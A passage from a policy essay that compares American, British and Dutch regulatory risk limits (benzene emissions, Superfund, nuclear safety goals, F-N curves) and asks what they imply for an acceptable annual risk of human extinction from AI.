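Hardly anyone stays at the most polluted spot for 70 years without leaving. Under the straight-line model, a person who lives there for ten years has a seventh of the risk estimated for 70 years.

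The potency estimate can add more caution. In its 2016 assessment of ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment, the EPA used the upper confidence limit, a deliberately high value that is still statistically compatible with the data. According to the agency's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal about the gas, the central estimate would have been up to three times lower. A different curve that also fitted the data could have lowered the result by a factor of up to two, and both changes together by a factor of up to five. Caution on that scale accounts for very little of the gap between regulatory limits and estimates of extinction risk from AI.

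The straight line may overstate the risk by much more. Bork objected that it shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". If small doses of a chemical do no lasting damage, the true risk to the neighbours could be zero. The EPA's method cannot distinguish that case from one in which the line is accurate.

The estimate covers one category of plant at a time, so the limit does not cap a person's total cancer risk from all the factories nearby. The EPA did, however, check whether benzene plants of the same type were close enough together to matter. The estimate is also of the chance of getting cancer, while Stevens's examples and most of the AI estimates concern death.

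### Applying the test to benzene

The EPA applied the new test to five sources of benzene. Makers of maleic anhydride, one of the five sources, had already stopped using the chemical. The table gives the estimates for the other four before and after the EPA's decisions.

| Source of benzene | Maximum individual risk | Cancer cases a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000, unchanged | 0.003, unchanged | No federal standard |
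| Storage vessels | From between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000 | From 0.05–0.1 to 0.04 | New controls |
| Coke by-product plants | From 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000 | From 2 to 0.05 | New controls |
| Leaks from pumps, valves and pipes | 6 in 10,000, probably overstated | 0.2, probably overstated | 1984 standards kept |

The first row covers the 13 plants that made ethylbenzene or styrene, the raw material of polystyrene. Existing controls removed at least 98% of the benzene from their vents. The most exposed neighbour had an estimated lifetime risk of two in 100,000, a fifth of the presumptive limit. About 600 people had risks of around one in 100,000, and about 400,000 others, at least 90% of the population within 20 kilometres, had risks below one in a million. The EPA expected the plants' benzene emissions to cause one cancer nationwide every 330 years and judged the risk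 acceptable.

The EPA then asked whether an ample margin of safety required more. Burning the remaining vapours in boilers or flares would have cost about $200,000 a year. This would have halved the highest individual risk, to about one in 100,000, and cut the national total from one cancer every 330 years to one every 1,000. The EPA called the cost small but "disproportionately large" compared with the improvement, and did not require the extra controls. They would have prevented 0.002 cases a year, at a cost of $100 million per cancer avoided. That is 50 times the cut-off of about $2 million per life saved in the review of 132 federal decisions.

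The EPA did require new seals and fittings on storage vessels. These cost $100,000 a year in total, or between $2 million and $10 million for each cancer prevented, and reduced the number of people with risks above one in a million from 900,000 to 100,000. The EPA rejected stricter controls, which would not have reduced the risk to the neighbour with the highest risk. They would have cost another $1.2 million a year and prevented one more case per century, at $120 million per case.

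Coke plants, which heat coal to make fuel for steelworks and recover benzene as a by-product, were the only source whose risk the EPA found unacceptable. The most exposed person near one had an estimated risk of seven in 1,000, or 70 times the presumptive limit. The new rule cut the plants' benzene emissions by 97% but still left a maximum individual risk of two in 10,000, twice the limit. The EPA accepted this because it believed the estimate was too high. It had assumed every plant would run at full capacity for 70 years, although the industry was shrinking. Only about 100 people had estimated risks above one in 10,000.

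These reasons concern health, as the court required. But even the stricter controls the EPA considered would not have brought the figure below two in 10,000, so a rigid limit might have closed plants. The level the EPA found acceptable matched what the equipment could achieve, which suggests that feasibility may be hard to keep out of a health-only decision.

About 80% of the cancers that the EPA still expected from coke plants, or 0.04 cases a year, would occur among some 70 million people whose individual risks were all below one in a million and averaged about one in 25 million. Anyone who compares complaints one against one would give these people almost no weight, but a regulator who wants to prevent as many cancers as possible would have to focus mainly on them.

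### The same range at Superfund sites

The EPA also uses the figures one in 10,000 and one in a million for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Under its 1990 regulations, the acceptable upper-bound lifetime cancer risk to an individual generally lies between the two. When the EPA sets targets for a clean-up, it starts from one in a million but may settle on a looser target within the range for practical reasons. If a site's total risk is already below one in 10,000, the EPA usually does not order a clean-up on account of cancer. It may therefore leave a site with a risk of five in 100,000 as it is, although that risk is 50 times the target it starts from when it does order a clean-up.

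Superfund's exposure assumptions are milder than those for air. Officials consider the highest exposure that could reasonably happen at a site, and they have traditionally assumed that a resident lives there for about 30 years instead of 70. The same risk figure can therefore mean somewhat different degrees of protection in two programmes of the same agency.

In 1989 the EPA insisted that its test for air pollutants did not apply to decisions under any other statute, including Superfund. Travis (1988) had argued against this separation while the benzene proposals were under discussion. He wanted a common upper limit on tolerable risk, which he called a "de manifestis" level, that agencies could use under many laws and that depended on the size of the exposed population.

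### The test in 2025 and 2026

Congress wrote the benzene approach into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The EPA now first sets standards for each industry based on the best control technology, and within eight years it must check whether the remaining risk leaves an ample margin of safety. The Act uses one in a million as a trigger for further standards, and environmental groups argued that the EPA therefore had to bring the most exposed person's risk below that level. The appeals court disagreed in 2008 and upheld the EPA's view that Congress had adopted the more flexible test of 1989. EPA (2025) recounts the ruling in a proposal on plants that burn hazardous waste and repeats the 1989 test almost word for word, including the presumptive limit of about one in 10,000.

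The agency completed its review of these plants in June 2026. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) covers about 160 furnaces, kilns and boilers. In it, the agency found the remaining risks acceptable and the margin of safety ample, and added no controls to reduce risk. It did set new requirements for hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen cyanide, under the part of the Act that deals with technology. EPA (2026) says in a fact sheet on the decision that no new cost-effective methods of reducing emissions were available.

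The EPA still uses the number but has been narrowing the circumstances in which it applies. In 2006 it found the risk from plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide acceptable. In 2016 it assessed the gas as far more potent than it had assumed in that review, and in 2024 it reviewed the risk again and imposed stricter standards. In the March 2026 proposal the EPA concluded that it had lacked the authority for a second risk review, because the Act provides for only one for each industry, within eight years, followed by regular reviews of technology. It proposed to withdraw the 2024 standards that rested on the second review. It also cited uncertainty about the 2016 assessment, although it had successfully defended that assessment in court.

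The EPA took a similar course in a final rule published a day later, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), on plants that make polyether polyols, ingredients of polyurethane foam. The agency limited the plants' ethylene oxide emissions through a technology review and did not complete the second risk review it had proposed. Adam Kron, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, welcomed the new limits but accused the agency of yielding to industry by leaving out the cancer risk, according to the group's *EPA Yields to Industry in Air Pollution Rule for Chemical Manufacturing Plants*.

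Under the reading of the law that the EPA proposed for sterilising plants, the agency compares the risk from each industry with the limit of one in 10,000 only once. If scientists later discover that a chemical is ten times as potent as they had thought, people living near a plant that emits it must rely on the technology reviews, in which the EPA may consider cost from the start and does not have to meet any limit on individual risk.

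## Nuclear power in the United States

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set a goal that an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' ordinary risk of accidental death, and that the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their ordinary risk of fatal cancer. The NRC uses an average estimate of the risk to an average neighbour, whereas the EPA uses a cautious estimate of the risk to the most exposed person.

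### How the NRC came to set a number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. For two decades engineers designed reactors to withstand certain severe accidents without working out how likely those accidents were. Nobody had a method for calculating the remaining risk until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the agency published in August 2025.

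In 1973 regulatory staff had already proposed that each reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious accident, defined by the radiation dose to people outside the plant. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, suggested the same figure for a much worse accident, one as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain more clearly how safe reactors had to be. The advisory committee responded in 1980 with a trial scheme that paired each safety goal with an upper limit above which a plant would be unacceptable. It set limits for the most exposed individual and for society. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to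 the power 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would have counted as nearly 4,000.

The NRC left most of this out of its final policy, which has no upper limit on individual risk, no number for society's total risk and no extra weight for large accidents.

### One-tenth of one per cent

The policy has two general goals. The first is that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the plants' risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

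Two numerical objectives measure whether plants meet these goals. The policy states each only as a percentage, 0.1% of a baseline death rate, but industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts them into annual probabilities of five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for fatal cancer.

| Cause of death | Who the average covers | Baseline risk per year | Permitted addition per year | Addition over 70 years |
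|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | People within one mile | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| Cancer | People within ten miles | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 1.4 in 10,000 |

In the American population of 1986, about 240 million, these baselines would mean 120,000 accidental deaths and 480,000 cancer deaths a year.

The cancer objective allows 140 times the FDA's lifetime figure of one in a million and slightly more than the EPA's presumptive limit of one in 10,000. The gap with the EPA's limit is wider in practice, because the NRC uses a mean rather than an upper-bound estimate of risk. Averaging risk across the people near a plant can also hide large differences between them. If the wind usually blows towards the east, people east of the plant may bear most of the risk while the average stays within the objective. In its 1982 draft, the NRC had promised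 that "no individual" would bear a significant additional risk, which is closer to what a contractualist would want.

The objectives do not become stricter when an accident could kill more people. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer objective, which the NRC described as a guideline for the population, was a limit on individual risk, because it did not depend on how many people were affected. A remote reactor and one beside a city can therefore have the same permitted risk per neighbour. By this measure, a hazard that might kill everyone is no worse than one that might kill a single person, if each individual's risk is the same.

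Many people in the industry had asked for 1% instead of 0.1%. The NRC replied that at the lower ratio, people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern, but it conceded that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Because the objectives are percentages, they depend on how dangerous life already is. If safer roads halved the rate of accidental death, the permitted risk of prompt death from a reactor would halve too. The cancer objective allows four times as much risk as the one for prompt death because cancer kills four times as many Americans as accidents do. It is hard to see why a reactor's neighbours should have less reason to object when more people die of other causes. The percentages make better sense as a test of whether the extra risk is large enough to notice. An AI risk of 10% over a decade, or about 1.05% a year, would fail that test, since it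 is 21 times the baseline rate of accidental death.

A plant does not have to meet the objectives to get a licence. The NRC decides separately whether a plant provides adequate protection, and in 1990 it said that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Once a plant provides adequate protection, the agency can order further safety improvements only if they would increase protection substantially and the benefits justify the cost. The 0.1% figures are therefore not an upper limit on tolerable risk, which an argument for refusing to permit AI would need.

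The NRC left sabotage out of the 1983 trial version of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but it said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. Estimates of extinction from AI have much the same problem, and the NRC's example suggests that a regulator can require precautions against a danger without first measuring it.

### From a damaged core to a death

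A risk of five in ten million a year is too small to observe directly, so analysts calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into stages.

1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. They then work out which safety systems would have to fail before the fuel was badly damaged, and multiply the frequency of the event by the probability of those failures. Adding up all the possible sequences gives the core damage frequency.
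2. They estimate how likely the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor, is to fail or be bypassed, and how much radioactive material would escape.
3. They model the weather, the evacuation and the doses that people would receive, and from these they estimate how many would die.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years. Its emergency generators fail in one of every 500 outages, and in a tenth of those cases power is not restored in time to prevent core damage. The core damage frequency from this sequence is 1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 a year. If the containment fails early in a tenth of these accidents, and one in 20 people within a mile then dies, the average risk to those people is five in 100 million a year, a tenth of the NRC's objective for prompt death.

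The NRC found it impractical to do the whole calculation routinely for every plant, so it mostly uses two substitutes from the earlier stages. One is a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The other is a large early release frequency of one in 100,000 per year, which covers major releases of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate. If a plant exceeds either figure, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that don't increase the risk.

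A meltdown is therefore much more likely than the death of any particular neighbour. If a plant is exactly at both substitute limits and the objective for prompt death, one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, and the average person within a mile has a one-in-20 chance of dying promptly from such a release, so that person's chance of dying promptly when the core is damaged is one in 200. At Three Mile Island the containment held and nobody died of acute radiation exposure. Stuart Russell's figure for an acceptable chance of a meltdown, one in ten million a year, is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage.

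With 100 reactors, roughly the number in the United States, a frequency of one in 10,000 a year for each reactor means one core-damage accident a century on average. The choice of this number partly reflected what engineers could prove. In 1980 the advisory committee had proposed one in 10,000 as its goal for a large-scale fuel melt. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower, because earthquakes, sabotage or several failures at once were possible. It therefore also wanted a limit on releases after a melt. Manufacturers later aimed for one in 100,000 in new designs. The NRC praised them for this target but declined in 1990 to require it.

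The calculated risk can also change greatly without any change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but after some recalculation they found it only twice as likely. Even so, these analysts could test parts and consult operating records, which people estimating the risk of extinction from AI cannot do.

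The objectives also cover only deaths. An accident that made a town permanently uninhabitable would not breach them if everyone got out in time. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a separate policy on property damage.

### The "below regulatory concern" policy

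In July 1990 the NRC tried to set an explicit de minimis level for radiation. Congress had told it in 1985 to consider exempting radioactive waste whose hazard was "below regulatory concern". The agency extended the idea to old nuclear sites, recycled metal and consumer products that contain a little radioactive material, such as smoke detectors.

The policy, published in the Federal Register (1990), set limits on the annual radiation dose from each exempted activity, averaged over the group of people with the highest exposure. The NRC converted doses into risks by assuming five fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem, the rem being a unit of radiation dose. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The calculation is:

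lifetime risk = annual dose in rem × 0.0005 × 70

| Annual dose | Role in the policy | Annual risk of fatal cancer | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | Limit for most exempted activities | 5 in a million | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 millirem | Interim limit for widely distributed products and materials | 5 in 10 million | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 millirem | Dose too small to include in the population total | 5 in 100 million | 3.5 in a million |

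These limits were generous. The NRC acknowledged that the FDA and the EPA had treated a lifetime risk of one in a million as insignificant. That risk corresponds to about 0.03 millirem a year under the NRC's formula, and the NRC's main limit was 350 times as high. The limit was also more than three times the EPA's presumptive limit, so the NRC could consider a risk too small to regulate even though the EPA would normally have called it unacceptable. It was two and a half times what a whole nuclear plant could add under the NRC's own cancer objective.

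The NRC defended the limits by comparing them with natural radiation. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more than people in Washington, and a return flight across the country adds about five millirem, but hardly anyone considers this when deciding where to live or whether to fly. The agency inferred that people accept differences of five to ten millirem. The inference is weak because many people have never heard of these differences, and because someone who moves to Denver benefits from the move, while a person exposed to recycled radioactive metal may not benefit and may not have been asked.

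The policy also covered the total dose to everyone exposed to an activity. If this was less than 1,000 rem a year, the NRC would not require further analysis or reduction of the total. By the NRC's formula, 1,000 rem a year corresponds to half a fatal cancer a year. Commissioner James Curtiss objected that 15 such exemptions could cause between five and ten cases of serious harm a year, and wanted a limit of 100 rem. He supported the individual limits but wanted the NRC to be able to refuse an exemption for an unsuitable use of radioactive material, however small the risk. The majority had decided not to consider whether an activity brought society a net benefit.

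Some states wanted to decide for themselves which waste to exempt, and environmental groups campaigned against the NRC's 1990 policy. The NRC suspended it indefinitely in 1991. Congress revoked both that policy and an earlier version from 1986 in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the agency formally withdrew them in August 1993 (NRC 1993). The NRC could still exempt particular products, but it no longer had a general threshold for doing so. Congress's rejection of a threshold that a regulator had openly announced for radiation counts against the idea that Americans have agreed on a level of risk too small to matter.

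### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In an executive order in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations and "adopt science-based radiation limits". He told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the same straight-line assumption that the EPA commonly makes about chemicals. He also questioned a rule, based on that model, that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits.

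The NRC has since adopted Part 53, a new way of licensing reactors. It affirmed the rule on 25 March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is open to a wider range of reactor designs and relies more on risk assessment, but applicants can still use the older routes. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, places the rule within the "wholesale revision" that the president ordered, although Congress had asked for such a framework in 2019. On the same day, the NRC announced a final rule to streamline environmental reviews, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

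Other changes were still proposals when last reported. One would let applicants rely on the energy and defence departments' earlier approvals and tests of a reactor design, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Another would abolish the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the NRC would keep its maximum doses and require stricter precautions as workers' doses approached them. The Energy Department had already dropped the requirement. In late August the NRC was still preparing to drop it, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

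The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that exposure standards were not changing. But Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The legal maximum for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year. Under the NRC's 1990 formula, someone who received that dose every year for 70 years would have a 3.5-in-1,000 risk of fatal cancer, 35 times the EPA's presumptive limit. Few people receive anywhere near that dose, partly because of the duty to keep reducing doses.

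The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Researchers find it very hard to tell whether doses this small cause any cancers. If the agency adopted a model with a safe threshold, the estimated cancer risk from small doses would fall to zero. Plants would then meet the 0.1% objective for cancer more easily, even if they released the same amount of radiation as before.

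## British and Dutch limits on single deaths and mass accidents

British and Dutch regulators limit the risk to one person, as American agencies do. They have also set guidelines for accidents that kill many people at once. These guidelines become stricter as the number of deaths rises, so one can calculate what they would imply for an accident that killed everybody.

### How Britain chose its annual limits

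The British limits began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE used "tolerate" to mean that people still expect someone to keep reviewing and reducing a risk, and "accept" to mean that they take it "pretty well as it is".

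HSE set its limit for workers at a risk of death of about one in 1,000 a year, the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE reasoned that the limit for a member of the public should be at least ten times lower. That gave one in 10,000 a year, which HSE observed happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It set the broadly acceptable level at one in a million a year, which is roughly a person's risk of being electrocuted at home and doesn't lead people to change how they behave.

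Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a stricter limit of one in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE kept one in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, saying it was "broadly achievable and measurable" for them.

| Limit on the risk of death | Annual risk | Risk over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% over 45 years of work |
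| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% over 70 years |
| Broadly acceptable for both | 1 in a million | 7 in 100,000 over 70 years |

Over a lifetime, the British broadly acceptable level and upper limit for the public are each 70 times as high as the American figures of one in a million and one in 10,000. But HSE said in 2001 that the British upper limits "rarely bite". Of the industries it listed for 1999–2000, the most dangerous group was agriculture, forestry and related work, where one worker in 12,984 died that year, a thirteenth of the permitted risk.

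Most of the protection comes from the duty, which applies between the two lines, to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Employers must start with recognised good practice, regardless of what a risk estimate shows. For example, a machine needs a guard even if people use it only briefly. Employers then compare the cost of any further precaution with the harm it would prevent, and they can refuse it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a valve costs £3,000 a year and prevents one death every 1,000 years, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £2,000 a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve, but the British test would probably require it.

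HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed position relative to the hazard. Near a nuclear plant, this might be a child who never leaves the closest house. The method prevents an employer from making a dangerous job count as safe by regularly dismissing and replacing workers so that nobody is exposed for long.

The framework is still in force. HSE states on its website that it still relies on the principles, and in June 2025 it said that it was moving the 2001 text to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the nuclear regulator, now a separate body, uses the same two figures for the public, one in 10,000 and one in a million a year.

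### Which criterion serves which limit

HSE bases the upper limits of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 on equity, the first of its three criteria. It says that in practice an individual's right to protection often becomes a maximum risk that nobody may exceed. Utility, the weighing of costs against benefits, is the main criterion both above and below the one-in-a-million line, and technology supplements equity and utility at every level of risk.

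HSE combined the equity, technology and utility tests because it thought each had failed when regulators applied it universally. An equity test can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. A technology test could require furniture factories to be as clean as factories that make medicines. A utility test sets no upper limit on risk, but HSE believed society refuses some risks either because the harm is too likely or because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE gave no numerical limit for risks refused for the second reason, which would seem to include extinction.

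Koessler and colleagues suggest that numerical risk thresholds in general may draw most strongly on utility, because they concern harms, benefits and general welfare more than individual liberties. HSE instead justifies its upper limits by an equity criterion, but that criterion explains only why the limits exist. HSE based their level on the risks that miners and roofers already tolerated. It also says the public's limit covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", so even here the benefit to others is part of the justification. Whether such a limit expresses contractualism is a separate question.

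Outright bans are rare and are not necessarily based on a numerical risk limit. Since 1967, British law has prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises readily. HSE cites it as a substance so hard to control that nobody could be confident in any precaution.

### The Dutch limit at a given location

Dutch regulators limit location risk, the yearly chance that a person who stayed at one spot continuously and without protection would die as a direct result of an accident with a hazardous substance. Gemeenteblad (2026), the gazette of Dutch municipalities, still gives this definition. For homes and other vulnerable buildings, the legal limit is one in a million a year. Because the person is hypothetical, the limit is the same however much time residents actually spend at home.

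A one in a million annual risk of death is the ceiling in the Netherlands and of little concern in Britain, but in practice the two countries are closer, at least for new housing. When a local authority consults HSE about building homes near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most developments where the risk exceeds ten in a million a year and has no safety objection below one in a million. It examines cases in between more closely. HSE is stricter here than at existing sites largely because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making an old plant safer can be expensive.

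### Limits on accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk can fail to account for danger to a crowd. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. Someone living on that site might face a risk of one in 100,000 a year, and each shopper's risk is tiny because they are there so briefly. But a major accident would still be a disaster because the shop is full of people.

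Regulators can cover this case with an F-N curve, which gives the highest tolerable frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The usual formula is:

F(N) = C / N^a

The constant *C* is the frequency permitted for accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if *a* is 1, and 100 times as rare if *a* is 2. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*a*.

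In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 people or more at a major industrial site should be intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This gives one point on a graph of accident frequency against number of deaths, with both axes logarithmic. An official study of the transport of dangerous substances had already used a line with a slope of −1. Drawing that slope through HSE's point gives a limit of *C*/N a year for accidents killing N or more people, where *C* = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch guideline was 0.001/N² a year, which has a slope of −2.

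| Deaths in one accident | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch guideline, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The British point comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. HSE had estimated the risk of a major accident there, and after safety improvements and discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The frequency has stayed fairly stable at one in 5,000 a year, but the number of victims linked to it has changed. In its nuclear document HSE associated that frequency with more than 1,500 casualties at Canvey, while the transport study used 500 deaths and the 2001 criterion uses 50. On a slope of −1, the 2001 criterion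 is ten times as strict as the transport study's, although HSE traces both to Canvey.

HSE also looked at other disaster risks that Britain accepted. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a tide flowing over it below one in 1,000 a year. The chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 people was about the same. HSE inferred that one in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster that was hard to avoid, and that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had a choice, as with nuclear power.

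The Dutch guideline on group risk was never a strict limit. A decree in Staatsblad (2004), the national law gazette, defined group risk as the yearly chance that an accident at a hazardous site kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people nearby. Local authorities compared the calculated risk with the guideline, called the orientation value, and had to account for their decision, according to Omgevingsweb's comparison of the old and new rules.

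The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, keeps the legal limit on location risk but changes how group risk is handled. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a paper from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, the Act replaces the national test with "attention areas", zones around a hazard where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people. An authority can meet its duty there by keeping buildings out, taking protective measures or limiting how many people are present, according to a presentation on environmental law by Post (2023).

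Dutch provincial policy still uses calculated group risk. Provinciaal blad's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale projectbesluiten* (2023) contains one province's rules for justifying group risk in its own projects, including the software for calculating it. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows that South Holland used to refer to national law for the orientation value but now sets it in its own policy.

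### Whether large accidents should count for more

On the British line, the permitted frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01 deaths a year, or one per century, whether an accident kills ten people or 1,000. According to HSE, the committee behind the transport study chose this slope without adjusting for aversion to large death tolls. Under the Dutch formula, accidents that kill ten people may cause an average of one death every 10,000 years, but accidents that kill 1,000 may cause only one every million years.

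The extra strictness can lead to more deaths if a regulator also uses it to set priorities. An agency might have the money to prevent either one accident that would kill 1,000 people or 200 accidents that would kill ten each. Preventing the small accidents would save 2,000 people. But if the agency weights each accident by the square of its deaths, the large one scores 1,000,000 and the small ones score 20,000 in total. The agency would then prevent the large accident, and 1,000 more people would die than if it had chosen by the number of lives saved.

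The main argument on the other side is that a large accident does damage that a count of deaths leaves out. HSE noted that a flood over the Thames Barrier or a serious accident at Canvey would have effects "well beyond killing numerous people", and that a very large nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable. HSE would ideally have combined all such harms into one measure, but it had no agreed way to weight them. In 2001 it still had no agreed way to compare a child's death with an elderly person's, or to weight the fear of irreversible harm to future generations. An exponent is a crude substitute because it gives the same extra weight to a crash that kills 100 people as to an explosion that kills 100 and destroys a town.

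Public alarm is another possible reason, but it does not closely follow the size of an accident. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. Britain then introduced a licensing scheme for commercial adventure activities, even though their past death rate was low and licensing was normally reserved for activities that could put many people at high risk. HSE attributes the decision to society's expectations of organisations that look after the young.

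These arguments for an extra penalty weaken when an accident would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to lose a home or trust in the authorities. An extra penalty for extinction would need a different basis, such as the loss of all later generations, which an F-N curve leaves out because it counts only the people who die.

### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

With about eight billion people in the world, the two formulas give these limits for an accident that kills everyone:

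- British line: 0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or roughly one in a trillion a year.
- Dutch guideline: 0.001 / (8 × 10⁹)² = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

At the British frequency, the event would happen on average once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. An AI risk of 10% over a decade, or about 1.05% a year, is roughly eight billion times the British figure.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each limit on its annual probability is also a limit on the annual risk to one person. The British limit is 800,000 times stricter than the one-in-a-million annual risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable for an individual. If HSE looked only at individual risk, it could treat the same annual chance of killing everybody as broadly acceptable. The stricter limit comes from adding up the deaths, which contractualism does not readily allow.

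Neither the British nor the Dutch authorities wrote their guidelines to cover human extinction. HSE describes its criterion as directly applicable only to major industrial installations and doubts whether it is valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The Dutch decree named no toll above 1,000. Going from 50 deaths to eight billion multiplies the toll by 160 million, so the resulting limit depends mostly on the slope. The advisory committee on American reactors once proposed an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths. A line with that exponent through the same British point would make the British limit for extinction more than 40 times stricter. The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 500 for accidents with 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion for extinction.

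Nobody could show that an activity met either limit. For a large release of radioactive material from a reactor, HSE aimed at no more than one in ten million years of operation, and it warned that "no-one can be completely certain that nothing has been overlooked". The chance of a serious mistake in a calculation that produced a risk of one in a trillion would be far greater than that risk. HSE's criterion applies to a single site, but the agency recognised that the total risk from all reactors in a national programme mattered, because any of them could have the accident. If ten AI developers each met a limit of one in a trillion, the combined risk could be ten times as high.

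Extrapolating the British rule to AI therefore does not produce a credible number, but under that rule the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of people who would die, even without extra weight for large accidents. A government that applied the rule to AI could not call a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction acceptable just because the same risk is acceptable for one person living near a chemical plant.

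When a hazard's likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences, so the decision does not depend on a probability.

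## Earlier limits on risks to all of humanity

The British and Dutch rules yield a limit for extinction only if someone extends them far beyond the accidents they were written for. Scientists have sometimes had to consider the risk of extinction directly. In the 1940s physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and in 1999 others asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Space agencies also have to consider it, because rocks brought back from Mars might contain something alive.

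### Igniting the atmosphere

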